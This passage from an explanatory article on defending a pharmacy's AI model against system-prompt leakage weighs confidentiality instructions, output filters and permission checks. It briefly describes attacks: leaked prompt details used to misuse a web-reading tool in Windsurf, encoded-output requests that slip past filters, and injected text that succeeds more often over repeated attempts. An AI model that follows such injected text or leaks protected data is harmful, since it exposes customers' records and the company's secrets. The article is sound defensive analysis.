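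For the same reason, these methods protect instructions but are unsuitable for data. If the numbers preserved the customer's prescriptions accurately enough for the assistant to quote them, an attacker could ask for them too. If they didn't, the assistant would give her wrong information about her medicines. Training took between 12 and 39 minutes per prompt on a powerful processor, which is acceptable for instructions that change twice a year but too slow for a record that changes with every order. The developer also needs access to the model's internals, which the pharmacy doesn't have if it rents the model.

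### Keeping the instruction as one layer

OWASP says a system prompt is not a secret, so the pharmacy should write its prompt assuming that customers will read it. OWASP also says the prompt is not a security control, so reading it or getting the model to ignore it shouldn't let a customer do anything he couldn't do otherwise.

The second demand is easier to overlook. Yang and colleagues cite a reported flaw in Windsurf, an AI programming tool, that let attackers use details from the leaked prompt to misuse a tool for reading web addresses and obtain sensitive settings files. The tool was insufficiently protected, so hiding the prompt better would have made the flaw harder to find but would not have fixed it.

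The confidentiality instruction is still worth keeping. It takes only one sentence, and it often stops plain requests, which are the only kind most customers would ever make. It also specifies what the company considers private, which a cooperative model can't always work out. The pharmacy should leave the protected value out of the instruction, since naming a value can make it more likely to appear, and keep the instruction short, since a long policy can increase leakage by suppression.

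A layer of defence adds less protection when it fails on the same attacks as the other layers. If an instruction stops 80 per cent of attacks and an output filter stops 90 per cent, together they let through 2 per cent if their failures are unrelated. But a request for encoded output can get past both. If every attack that gets past the filter also gets past the instruction, 10 per cent get through, and the instruction adds nothing. A permission check on the record adds more, because its failures do not depend on the wording of the request.

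### When is a prompt enough?

A company could reasonably rely on a prompt alone if a disclosure would do little harm or if hardly anyone is likely to try. For something that is lost once it is out, such as the discount code, the expected loss is roughly

harm of a disclosure × chance that at least one attempt succeeds

For customer records, where each disclosure harms a different person, it is

harm of each disclosure × expected number of disclosures

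A model that resists most single attacks can still fail when an attacker keeps trying. According to Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, quoted by Narisetty and colleagues, hostile text in programming tasks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38 per cent for ten and 99 per cent for a hundred. Anthropic's figures measure how often an attacker can redirect the model, so they don't show how often a prompt would leak data.

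| Material in the pharmacy's prompt | Harm of one disclosure | Likely attempts | Is the prompt enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions about tone and returns | Almost none | Some, from the curious | Yes |
| The date of a sale to be announced on Friday | Slight, and gone by Friday | Few | Usually |
| The staff discount code | Moderate, until the company changes it | Many, because it is worth money | No |
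| The key to a paid mapping service | Potentially large bills | Many, by automated programs | No |
| A customer's prescriptions | Serious and permanent | Few, but from people with a motive | No |

The judgement also depends on who the users are. If only pharmacists can use an assistant, and they are all already allowed to read the wholesale price list, leaking the list to one of them does no harm. An instruction not to mention the list in front of customers is then enough.

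The company can estimate the harm before it launches the assistant, but the number of attempts is much harder to predict because a customer who finds a request that works can post it online right away.
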